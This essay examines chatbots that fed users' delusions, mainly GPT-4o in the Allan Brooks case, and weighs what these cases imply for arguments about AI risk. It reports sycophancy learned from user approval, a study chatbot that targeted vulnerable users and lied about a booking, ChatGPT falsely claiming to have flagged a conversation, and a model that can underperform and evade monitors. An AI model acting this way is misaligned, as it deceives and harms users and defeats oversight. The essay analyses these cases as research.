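Few real users would reward that, so Williams and colleagues made the test harder. They changed the population until only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and behave properly with everyone else. It identified them from background details, such as a hint that the person was gullible or depended on the chatbot, and the result held when the researchers removed the direct hints of gullibility. When they gave it two users who differed only in such traits, it gave them opposite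 advice.

Training moves towards a chatbot that encourages only the 2 per cent of users who approve of being encouraged, because that chatbot gets the highest score. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98 per cent, and encouraging nobody would lose the approval of the 2 per cent.

The obvious remedies did not work well. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though the model did better on standard safety tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In another setting, the chatbot had learned to lie about having booked a ticket when the booking system had failed. With filtering, it stopped lying but began talking people out of the trip.

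The results of this experiment may not apply directly to the delusion cases. The users were simulated, the largest model tested was small by commercial standards, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, whereas Brooks's went on for weeks. When the researchers tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, in which Wen and others found that training on human ratings could teach models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. That supports the general idea, but in much milder circumstances.

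The April update was in effect a second test, this time using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. It confirmed that rewarding approval produces flattery, but not the targeting of vulnerable users, since the updated model, HH, flattered nearly everybody, including a man joking about cereal. OpenAI noticed within a weekend because the flattery was so widespread. A model that flattered only people on the edge of a delusion would not have drawn mass complaints. Less notorious versions of GPT-4o may have behaved a little like that, but we can't tell from Moore and colleagues' chat logs.

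The experiment partly supports both the incentives account and the control account. Training on users' clicks is a choice, and it appeals to companies because the data is free and satisfied users are good for business. But once Williams and colleagues had made that choice, they could not easily remove the consequences, even though they had no commercial reason to keep them.

### Training that worked on the wrong target

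Some people think that both Soares and the families have misdescribed what happened. When Yudkowsky wrote that the cases falsified alignment by default, someone replied on X that they confirmed it, because the model had given the user exactly what he wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, answered that the term could be used that way, but that the default was then rather terrible. He called it "misalignment by default". In his view, the model learns the best available way to score well in training. For ChatGPT that largely meant earning a thumbs up, and with some users it can do that by feeding a delusion.

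An essay on LessWrong that summer made a similar argument in a friendlier tone. It said that human feedback had worked, though not in the way anyone had hoped, because people want a flattering chatbot much as they want to scroll through bad news for hours. It also cited a companion character from xAI whose jealousy was deliberate, since its instructions told it, in capital letters, to be extremely jealous. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, Jared Moore, the computer scientist who led the study of chat logs, attributes the problem less to an evil AI than to a miscalibrated "social calculus".

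Whether this behaviour was misalignment depends on whose wishes the AI is supposed to follow. The newsletter jasmi.news, which discussed the question after the April update, quotes a definition from Paul Christiano, who pioneered this kind of training at OpenAI. An AI is aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If H is OpenAI, GPT-4o was misaligned, at least on paper, because the company's Model Spec discourages sycophancy.

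If H is the user, the reply on X has some force for Alexander Taylor, who did want Juliet to answer him. It doesn't work for Brooks, who wanted the truth and repeatedly asked for it. The model instead gave him reassurance, the kind of answer that people tend to reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with this middle view more than it may seem. They write in If Anyone Builds It that "you don't get what you train for". Mowshowitz argues that the company did get what it trained for, but that it trained for the wrong thing. AI researchers call a badly chosen reward a failure of outer alignment. They call it a failure of inner alignment when the model learns aims that differ from the reward. An outer failure is less mysterious and easier to blame on someone, because people chose the reward.

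The events of April look mostly like an outer alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay in what training rewarded. OpenAI gave more weight to approval and got a model that sought approval. Soares's claim that the model went beyond what training rewarded looks doubtful here. A/B testers preferred the updated model, HH, and came back to it more often, and when OpenAI's teams analysed the update, they concluded that they had put too much weight on conversations users liked. The complaints came from the company's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Soares could still reply, probably correctly, that users can like HH on average and dislike its worst replies.

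Soares's account better explains the strangest replies. It is unlikely that many raters rewarded a chatbot for telling a man he could fly. But a model that had learned from millions of mild conversations to agree and raise the stakes might do the same with Eugene Torres, even when its replies no longer resembled anything people had approved. Mowshowitz would presumably accept that, and Soares would call the habit a proxy goal. They still disagree about whether a better-chosen reward would have prevented the behaviour. Even Mowshowitz expects more of it if models become more capable and the training methods stay the same.

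Comparing companies is one way to judge whether chatbots feed delusions because of corporate greed or because the behaviour is hard to prevent. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a LessWrong post written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, blames GPT-4o's flattery on the company's wish to increase engagement and treats it as one of several failures peculiar to OpenAI. The writer later added a note telling readers to discount most of the post, because a prediction that Anthropic's Claude was better had failed. That prediction was not about sycophancy, but a comparison with Google also makes it harder to blame the delusions on OpenAI's greed alone. Google's Gemini could also slip into delusional talk, and Google does not depend on a chatbot for its income.

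### What "knew better" can mean

A model could recognise a delusion when someone describes it and still fail to do so thousands of messages into a conversation where it has helped build the delusion.

*Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of the Times report, traces Brooks's theory to a video about the digits of pi that his eight-year-old son wanted him to watch. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number, and the theory grew from there. Gemini, which he had through his job, rejected the finished theory. That doesn't prove that ChatGPT could have done so, because Gemini is a different model from a different company. The reporters also led Gemini into delusional talk, which is more informative because the model was the same and only the conversation had changed.

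The models may simply get confused in long conversations. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, leans towards that explanation in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), saying that chatbots can then have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory. OpenAI's response to the Brooks story hints at another possibility, since a spokesperson said the company was working on "getting scenarios like role play right". The model may have treated the conversation as a story it was writing with Brooks, in which case it was mistaken about whether he was role-playing, not about the mathematics.

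Soares says that a model shown such a conversation will reject its claims, yet when Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT within his own conversation whether his theory was true, it said yes. Perhaps the answer depends on who is asking, since Brooks hoped the theory was true and a stranger showing the model a transcript would not. If ChatGPT would have told a stranger the truth and Brooks a falsehood at the same point in the conversation, then it had the knowledge but its tendency to please overrode it, which is close to what Soares believes. If it would have misled both, it did not know the theory was false. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 but presumably still has it, and could test this by stopping a copy of the transcript every few hundred messages and asking the question both as Brooks and as a stranger.

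Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran some of the company's safety tools on the Brooks transcript. According to Futurism, they marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming that Brooks was special. The tools are separate from the chatbot, so these results are good evidence of what OpenAI could have known, but not of what the chatbot could detect during the conversation.

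The best evidence that a model can use such knowledge selectively comes from the simulated users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave good advice to one user and bad advice to another who was almost identical, so it could have given both the good advice. When the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it almost never decided against the harmful reply. Its reasoning usually justified encouraging the user as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the facts, and only rarely included a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Taken at face value, though, this reasoning resembles self-deception more than deliberate malice, and a model that can always find a kind reason for the rewarded answer is not much safer than a malicious one.

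A later experiment makes confusion in long conversations look less inevitable. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested five models on the same escalating delusional conversation, at three different lengths, and human raters judged what each model wrote next. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly, and tended to get worse as the conversation grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and intervened more strongly when given more of the conversation, so a long delusional transcript evidently contains plenty of warning signs that a model can respond to. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Instant, so it did learn how to build a chatbot that handled this test better. It may not have known how in April 2025, but it knew then that the version of GPT-4o it was restoring flattered people too much.

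## Whether companies have been able to stop it

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that developers tried hard to stop chatbots from feeding delusions, and failed. In August 2025 they wrote in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that the behaviour had gone on "for months upon months" while the companies were criticised heavily in the press. They cited an essay by Kaj Sotala as evidence that the behaviour was still easy to produce in July. But OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update less than four months before they wrote, which left little time to retrain a model and check the result. There is now about another year of evidence, and OpenAI has published the most detailed figures.

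### What OpenAI had tried by August 2025

In April OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o and rewrote its system prompt. For GPT-5, released on 7 August, it also changed the training, scoring the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and using the scores as a reward signal.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives figures for the fall in sycophantic replies that the company had announced. On a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version and 0.040 for its slower reasoning version. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

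None of these figures is about delusions. The same report says that OpenAI was still researching emotional dependence and mental distress, which it found hard to measure and believed to be rare. That autumn OpenAI built a test of difficult conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and ran it on the version of GPT-5 in use since 15 August. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 27.3 per cent of that version's replies were acceptable under OpenAI's policies. OpenAI had built the test around cases its models were getting wrong, so a low score was to be expected and does not measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. Still, the model handled most of these conversations badly, even though it flattered users far less than GPT-4o did.

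The supplement treats flattery and delusion as more or less one problem. It admits that the companies had announced little about AI psychosis, and uses their response to flattery as a substitute. "Tried and failed" is a poor description of OpenAI's work on either problem. By August the company had largely succeeded in reducing flattery, on its own tests, and had barely begun to train its models for conversations with deluded people.

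### The warnings in Allan Brooks's case

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's transcripts, doubts that the company had done even the easy things. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

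Warning signs are easier to find when you already know the conversation ended badly. A classifier that flags most of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks may also flag many harmless chats, and we can't estimate how many from Adler's analysis of one transcript. The number matters because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI could have narrowed the search by looking first at unusually long conversations like Brooks's, which took 300 hours over three weeks.

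Brooks also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff himself, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts. Nolan reports that the answers were largely generic or beside the point, and included advice on personalisation settings. Staff did not need to understand how neural networks work to pass his messages on.

Another of Adler's findings better supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. After Brooks realised what was happening, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review and that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. It had no way of doing this. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature. Inventing a safety procedure to reassure a distressed user does nothing for OpenAI's revenue, and it is hard to believe that anyone there wanted ChatGPT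 to do it.

Adler does not think the problem is intrinsic to AI or impossible to solve, and said he was shocked that the leading companies hadn't solved it. He recommends mostly routine measures: staffing the support team properly, using the classifiers, and nudging people to end long chats and start new ones. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

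### The October update and the models after it

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote sample answers or rated the model's replies. On a test involving delusion, psychosis and mania, 92.6 per cent of the new version's replies were acceptable, up from 27.3 per cent for the version from only seven weeks earlier. On a similar test of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, the share rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent.

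By other measures the improvement was smaller. OpenAI estimated that in real conversations about mental health, replies that fell short of its guidelines were 65 per cent less common than in August. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which limits how exact any such figure can be. OpenAI did not say how common the bad replies had been before the 65 per cent drop, the same omission that Muldowney and Bender had complained about in August. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's general caution that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

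GPT-4o stayed in use for months after this. OpenAI had removed it when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying customers when some of them protested. By October, OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, half a year after restoring it. So OpenAI replaced the model behind many of the best-known cases but never really repaired it. The delay in retiring it was a commercial decision and isn't evidence that the company couldn't do better.

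OpenAI lost some of its October gains in November 2025. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that acceptable replies on the mental health test fell from 94.4 per cent for the October model to 88.3 per cent for its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, which means the failure rate about doubled. Small differences on this test mean little, because the October model's score had moved by almost two points between reports. On emotional reliance, the failure rate roughly quadrupled, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. These tests are meant to be close to a worst case, and typically use very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly and the new model has to recover. Early measurements with real users suggested a slight improvement in mental health conversations, though with low statistical confidence.

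OpenAI then moved to a harder kind of test, in which a simulated user reacts to what the chatbot writes and every reply counts, not just the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports, for four successive default models, the percentage of replies that complied with company policy.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) | 81.8 | 97.6 | 84.2 |
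| GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 99.9 | 96.3 | 91.3 |

This comes close to solving the problem of delusions and mania, at least as OpenAI tests it. According to a lawsuit described in Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from a manic user in 48 hours. A conversation of that length would contain about 266 bad replies at GPT-5.1's rate and one or two at GPT-5.5's. Both numbers should be lower in practice, because real conversations are less adversarial than the test.

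Bad replies about self-harm have been harder to reduce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model did worse than its predecessor on both the fixed and the simulated self-harm tests, although the company saw no increase in bad replies in trials with real users. The next model was no better. By August, the score on the fixed test had risen from 84.6 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant to 93.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a separate table that OpenAI published with its updates to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test, with significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intentions.

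Both slips occurred in models that OpenAI was trying to make more pleasant. It described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational, and released it a month after Nick Turley warned that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. It advertised GPT-5.3 Instant as having fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Two releases are too few to establish a trade-off between warmth and safety, but this is the pattern you would expect if there were one.

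### Tests by outsiders

When a developer trains a model to score well on a scoring program, the model may improve at little else, so it matters whether outsiders have found the same improvement.

One researcher spent ten days on an early test, published on LessWrong in August 2025. Grok 4 played nine people who were losing touch with reality, each of whom sent twelve increasingly disturbed messages to eleven chatbots. Grok 4 also graded the replies. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did worst, and encouraged one simulated user to go through with something that would probably have killed him. GPT-4o played along for most of a conversation but pushed back when the user began to put himself in danger. GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 did well, and so did Kimi K2, another Chinese model, which bluntly told users they needed a doctor.

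In contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on Spiral-Bench, a test released two weeks earlier in which Kimi K2 plays an overeager seeker who enjoys exploring big ideas and drifts into delusion. To find out why the results differed, the LessWrong researcher used Kimi K2 instead of Grok 4 to play his own characters, which made no apparent difference. But Claude gave wild replies to messages in the style of Spiral-Bench, which it had not done with his characters' messages. He guessed that this was because his characters were visibly in trouble, after a divorce or a lost job, while the seekers seemed to be having a good time.

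If he was right, Claude had learned to be careful with people who seemed unhappy, but not necessarily with people who were deluded. Brooks was much more like a seeker. He was excited about the number pi, and a chatbot looking for signs of unhappiness might have missed him.

Researchers at MIT used a language model to simulate more than 2,000 variations of 18 publicly reported cases in which chatbot conversations had worsened someone's psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition. A colleague with a background in psychology checked a sample for plausibility. Wong reports that the researchers wanted to map the situations in which chatbots make people better or worse. Such a map might help a company see which situations its own tests leave out, but it doesn't measure whether chatbots have improved since 2025.

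The most useful outside evidence on that point is the 2026 experiment, described earlier, in which human raters judged how five models continued the same delusional conversation. GPT-5.2 Instant did much better than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had not trained its models on those judgements. This is a good reason to think OpenAI's models have really improved, and have not just learned to score well on the company's own grading software.

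All of these tests except the last rely on simulated people, who write too well. A reader of the LessWrong experiment who had studied real transcripts objected that the most common message from a real user in this state is something like "yes" or "okay". The tests are also short, and twelve messages are a poor substitute for three weeks of conversation. Morrin et al. (2026), in JMIR Mental Health, argue that the risk to a user's mental health develops over time, and that tests should resemble the harms now appearing in real use. OpenAI calls it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to get AI to recognise a risk that only becomes clear over time.

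### What the differences between models imply

Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of each other in November 2025. Given the same delusional conversation, Gemini did badly and Claude did well. Both companies train large language models on human writing and then adjust them with feedback. If that general method made the behaviour unavoidable, Claude should have done badly too.

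This weakens the claim that companies in general could not stop it. By late 2025 at least two companies could build a chatbot that handled such conversations properly, so a company whose chatbot still did badly was probably behind on this problem or had given it less priority. Families suing over Gemini will presumably argue this, since their case is easier to make if a competitor was selling a safer product at the time.

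It is less clear that the better companies could control the result precisely. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored 88.3 per cent on the fixed mental health test, on the same day as GPT-5.1 Thinking, a slower version that reasons before it answers. OpenAI gives the Thinking model's score as 68.4 per cent. The previous Thinking model had scored 46.6 per cent, although the August sycophancy figures had made GPT-5's reasoning version look like the safest model. So OpenAI had a method that worked on one model and had either not applied it fully to the other or found that it didn't carry over. I suspect the former, since the October update was for the default model, which most people use. The gap did not last, and in March 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* reported that the new reasoning model beat its predecessors on all the simulated mental health tests.

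Differences in training may partly explain why models differ. A commenter on the LessWrong experiment noted that Kimi K2's developers had relied comparatively little on human feedback and more on tasks with checkable answers. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky repeated his suspicion that any reinforcement learning on human responses may lead directly to flattery, manipulation and "AI-induced insanity". A strong version of this now looks doubtful, because OpenAI's later models do well and it has presumably not given up human feedback. But OpenAI did have to add a separate penalty for flattery and a good deal of special training, which is roughly what you would expect if human feedback encourages flattery and developers have to counteract it.

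### How the predictions have done

In June 2025, Yudkowsky expected companies to soon stop chatbots from overtly driving visibly disturbed people further into madness. This came true for OpenAI's default model within about four months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were still doing badly at the end of the year.

The August prediction that the number of people affected would fall is hard to check, because the tests measure what chatbots write and the hospital studies do not track how the rate of illness changes from one model to the next. Much better replies have probably made some difference, but nobody has shown how much.

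Yudkowsky and Soares's bolder prediction was that the problem would keep coming back in subtler forms, but they never defined what counts as a recurrence. I would count a model that passes the tests its developer trained it for but feeds delusions in conversations that don't resemble those tests. I would also count a model that slowly makes a user more certain of something false without any single reply breaking a rule.

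So far there is little of either. Claude Sonnet 4's split results come close to the first kind, but they date from August 2025, before most of the patches, so they cannot be a recurrence after them. In GPT-5.1, the old problem returned in a milder form, and OpenAI found it with its own test. Such relapses are common in ordinary software.

The second kind could be happening without anyone noticing. OpenAI counts the replies that violate policy in simulated conversations, so a chatbot that harmed users through a thousand individually acceptable replies would get a perfect score. Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar worry when GPT-5 came out. He thought that making flattery subtler was a large improvement in the short term, but that training against visible flattery teaches a model to keep people from noticing it. A good test would measure users' beliefs before and after several weeks of conversation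 and compare them with the beliefs of people who had talked to a different chatbot.

Yudkowsky has a related objection to the clinicians' approach. He wrote on LessWrong that teaching an AI to steer people gently towards its own view, as a therapist might with a psychotic patient, trains it to manipulate, and that he would rather it "blurt out" that the user is wrong. OpenAI's published example of a good reply is more direct than he feared. When a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model first tells him that no aircraft can do that, then suggests ways to calm down.

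Yudkowsky and Soares could also point to different misbehaviour, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. But if any new fault in any AI system counts as confirmation, their prediction was bound to succeed. Naming the fault in advance would have made the prediction far more impressive.

They added that the game would last only until AIs became smart enough to fake the behaviour that engineers look for. Newer evidence somewhat supports this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and can go undetected when it deliberately underperforms on a test. It did this when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, and in other tests it respected safety restrictions better than the older model. The ability to fake behaviour therefore partly exists, but there is no evidence that any chatbot uses it to hide a tendency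 to encourage delusions. OpenAI also warns that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show, so a clean score in 2026 is a little less reassuring than it would have been in 2025.

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that the companies' patches would make some progress, and they would have been wrong if the companies had made none. They deserve some credit for this, since they could easily have predicted no progress. Their prediction that the problem would recur can't be proven wrong, because a recurrence that hasn't happened yet could still happen later.

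There is a further difficulty in their saying beforehand that a fix would not change their view. If the persistence of a behaviour is evidence for a theory, then its disappearance has to be evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives even odds to strange drives and to roughly right aims. She thinks the behaviour would survive a year of serious effort with probability 0.9 under strange drives and 0.6 under right aims. Then her probability for strange drives should become:

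if it survives: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

if it mostly disappears: 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20 per cent

Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid the drop to 20 per cent by saying that a fix was likely under their theory too, and their footnotes say something like this. But then persistence was almost equally likely under both theories, so the months of flattery in 2025 were hardly evidence for theirs in the first place. They would do better to rely on the fact that the behaviour appeared at all, and to drop the claim that the companies had tried hard and failed. OpenAI's score on delusions rose from 27 to 93 per cent within two months once it trained for them directly.

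## Whether the cases say anything about superintelligent AI

OpenAI's progress on delusions leaves open what the chatbot cases imply about AI far more capable than a chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument contains at least three conclusions on that subject, in rising order of strength:

- Ordinary training does not guarantee good behaviour.
- Ordinary training tends to produce proxy goals.
- A superintelligence built by such training would kill everyone.

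The cases prove that there is no guarantee, give some support to the claim about proxy goals, and add very little to the claim about extinction. In public arguments, people often treat these three claims as one, so someone who doubts the claim about extinction feels obliged to deny that anything was wrong with the chatbot.

### No guarantee of good behaviour

GPT-4o's conversations with Allan Brooks show that ordinary training doesn't always produce a well-behaved chatbot. But they are weak evidence about how often, or how badly, the next model will misbehave. Similarly, if a passenger already thinks that one flight in five million crashes, a single crash gives her little reason to change her mind about tomorrow's flight.

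Even defenders of alignment by default tend not to claim that models always behave well. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* cites an experiment in which a language model acting as a trader could profit from inside information. When its instructions strongly discouraged this, the rate of insider trading was nearly, but not exactly, zero. The post treats the result as confirmation that a model behaves well once it knows what people want.

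How much "not exactly" matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users will see a rare failure many times and can correct it, though too late for the people it harmed. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct the failure. If they are right, the lack of a guarantee is a strong reason for caution, whatever drives the AI has. But their argument is alarming because of its premise about superintelligence, and the chatbot cases do not support that premise.

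### Proxy goals

The evidence for proxy goals is stronger than some critics allow. OpenAI trained GPT-4o by rewarding approval, which usually accompanies help, and the model kept seeking approval even from people it wasn't helping.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the comparison with evolution that Soares uses to explain this. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and write that their critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can shape an animal's brain only through its genes, which hold very little information compared with the brain and nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", just as someone who grows up where everybody condemns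 lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

S.K., the LessWrong commenter who annotated their essay, replies that upbringing often fails, for example at preventing extramarital sex. But if Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent is precise, a badly chosen target such as users' clicks becomes more of a problem, because the model learns the target closely, including where it differs from what anyone wanted. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out proxy goals, but it does weaken the claim that they are unpredictable. Yudkowsky and Soares need that claim, because a developer who can predict a proxy goal can test for it.

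Nobody knows exactly what GPT-4o was pursuing. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a particular kind of user satisfaction, an upbeat rhythm in the user's replies, or, more likely, a mixture too peculiar to guess. They also allow that six hours into a conversation, ChatGPT may temporarily lose access to its knowledge about treating psychotic people, which would not be evidence of a goal.

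### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way of checking how far the cases ought to move anyone. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there are only two hypotheses:

- **A, the lasting gap:** the difference between what training produces and what developers want persists as AI becomes more capable.
- **B, the fixable flaw:** chatbots fed delusions because of commercial choices, and companies can correct this.

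Someone starts by giving the lasting gap a probability of 20 per cent. She thinks cases like Brooks's were 90 per cent likely if there is a lasting gap. She thinks they were 70 per cent likely even if there is only a fixable flaw, because companies competing for users would probably have let something like this happen. Her new probability for the lasting gap is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 24 per cent

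The cases may have horrified her, but her estimate rises by only four points because she expected something of the kind under either hypothesis. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, 90 to 70.

Failure after a sustained effort to fix the behaviour would be much better evidence, because a company under public attack ought to be able to remove a mere commercial flaw. If she thinks such a failure is 60 per cent likely with a lasting gap and 20 per cent likely with a fixable flaw, she gets:

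(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 43 per cent

Her estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the companies really tried and failed. If they try and succeed, the likelihoods are the remaining 40 and 80 per cent, and her estimate falls to 11 per cent. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities, treating each piece of evidence separately.

| Starting probability of a lasting gap | After the cases alone | After a failed effort to fix them | After a successful effort |
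|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 3% |
| 20% | 24% | 43% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 84% | 92% | 67% |

Two people who start with probabilities of 5 and 80 per cent can read the same transcripts, agree on how likely that evidence is under each hypothesis, and end up at 6 and 84. Much of the disagreement over the chatbot cases probably comes from different starting points like these. The participants disagreed about AI long before the Brooks case became public, and the cases are too weak as evidence to bring them to agreement.

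The likelihoods are just as open to dispute. OpenAI had so little time by August 2025 that it might have had a 50 per cent chance of failing even if the flaw was fixable. The person who started at 20 per cent would then end at 23 per cent instead of 43. OpenAI's record since October 2025 belongs mostly in the last column. Google's and xAI's records are harder to place because it is unclear how hard either company tried.

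She also shouldn't treat each case as independent evidence, because many of the best-known ones involve GPT-4o. Once she has seen a few transcripts from it, both hypotheses predict more of the same. If she treated ten cases as independent, each with the same 90 to 70 ratio, she would wrongly go from 20 per cent to about 76.

### From a lasting gap to extinction

Even a lasting gap would not by itself kill anyone. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a series of claims that must all be true: AI develops preferences, they conflict with ours, it acts on them by getting rid of humanity, it succeeds, and people cannot learn to manage the danger by trial and error.

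If the lasting gap covers the links about preferences, and the remaining links have a combined probability of 30 per cent (again an invented number), the cases raise the probability of extinction from 6 per cent to a little over 7. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the remaining links close to certainty, but for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

The Changing Lanes reviewer thought the book never established even that a capable AI must want things, but later moved somewhat towards the book's view because of an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. When told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, the models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time. When told that a positive grade would bring the punishment, they gave positive grades 3 per cent of the time. The transcripts were identical, so the difference must have come from what the models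 expected to happen. Brooks's case is weaker evidence about what a model wants, partly because nobody can rerun his three weeks with one thing changed.

Even a modest probability of disaster might justify drastic policies. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant argues that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that a race to superintelligence would end well. Another replies that a 10 per cent chance of ruin is not the book's claim. Both seem right. Someone can oppose the race without believing the book's title, and the chatbot cases are more useful to that person than to someone defending near-certainty.

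### What the published critics say about the cases

Three of the book's more careful critics mention the cases, but none examines one in detail. Barnett and colleagues quote an entry about delusion, psychosis and suicide from Yudkowsky and Soares's list of worrying behaviour, then respond to the list as a whole. They say that all of the behaviour is human, not alien, and that it is rare. They develop the example of Grok's antisemitism, which they call human because Hitler was human.

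Humans also flatter troubled people, but S.K. thinks other parts of GPT-4o's behaviour were stranger, such as a persona obsessed with spirals that had users post messages about it on Reddit. Two of Anthropic's models showed a similar fascination. The models may be imitating human mystical writing, which often mentions spirals, but few people would call an obsession with spirals a familiar human motive.

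It is also unclear why human faults should be reassuring. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that were morally similar to humans. A commenter on a repost of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the question of alien preferences a red herring, and thought that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous because that person's preferences would probably be selfish.

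Clara Collier worries about superintelligence herself but thinks the book argues badly. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, she writes that chatbots flatter people into dependency and psychosis for a "very comprehensible reason", which is that flattery increases engagement and engagement makes money. But that is the company's motive. It may explain why training rewarded flattery, but it does not settle what the trained model aims at.

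Collier also says that current techniques deal reasonably well with such problems. Her example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist in 2023. She does not claim that anyone had fixed the chatbot-induced delusions. That claim would have been premature when she wrote in September 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI's October update.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) considers whether people could use AI to help them align superintelligence. He mentions in passing that chatbots occasionally encourage delusional or suicidal thinking, as a reason their help might be unreliable. His point doesn't depend on a theory about drives. Brooks got assurances from a chatbot that his mathematics was sound, and a safety researcher may get the same assurances about a flawed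 proof.

### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues object mainly to Yudkowsky and Soares's method. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They also object to how the pair treat good behaviour by AI. They argue by analogy that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence of a plot.

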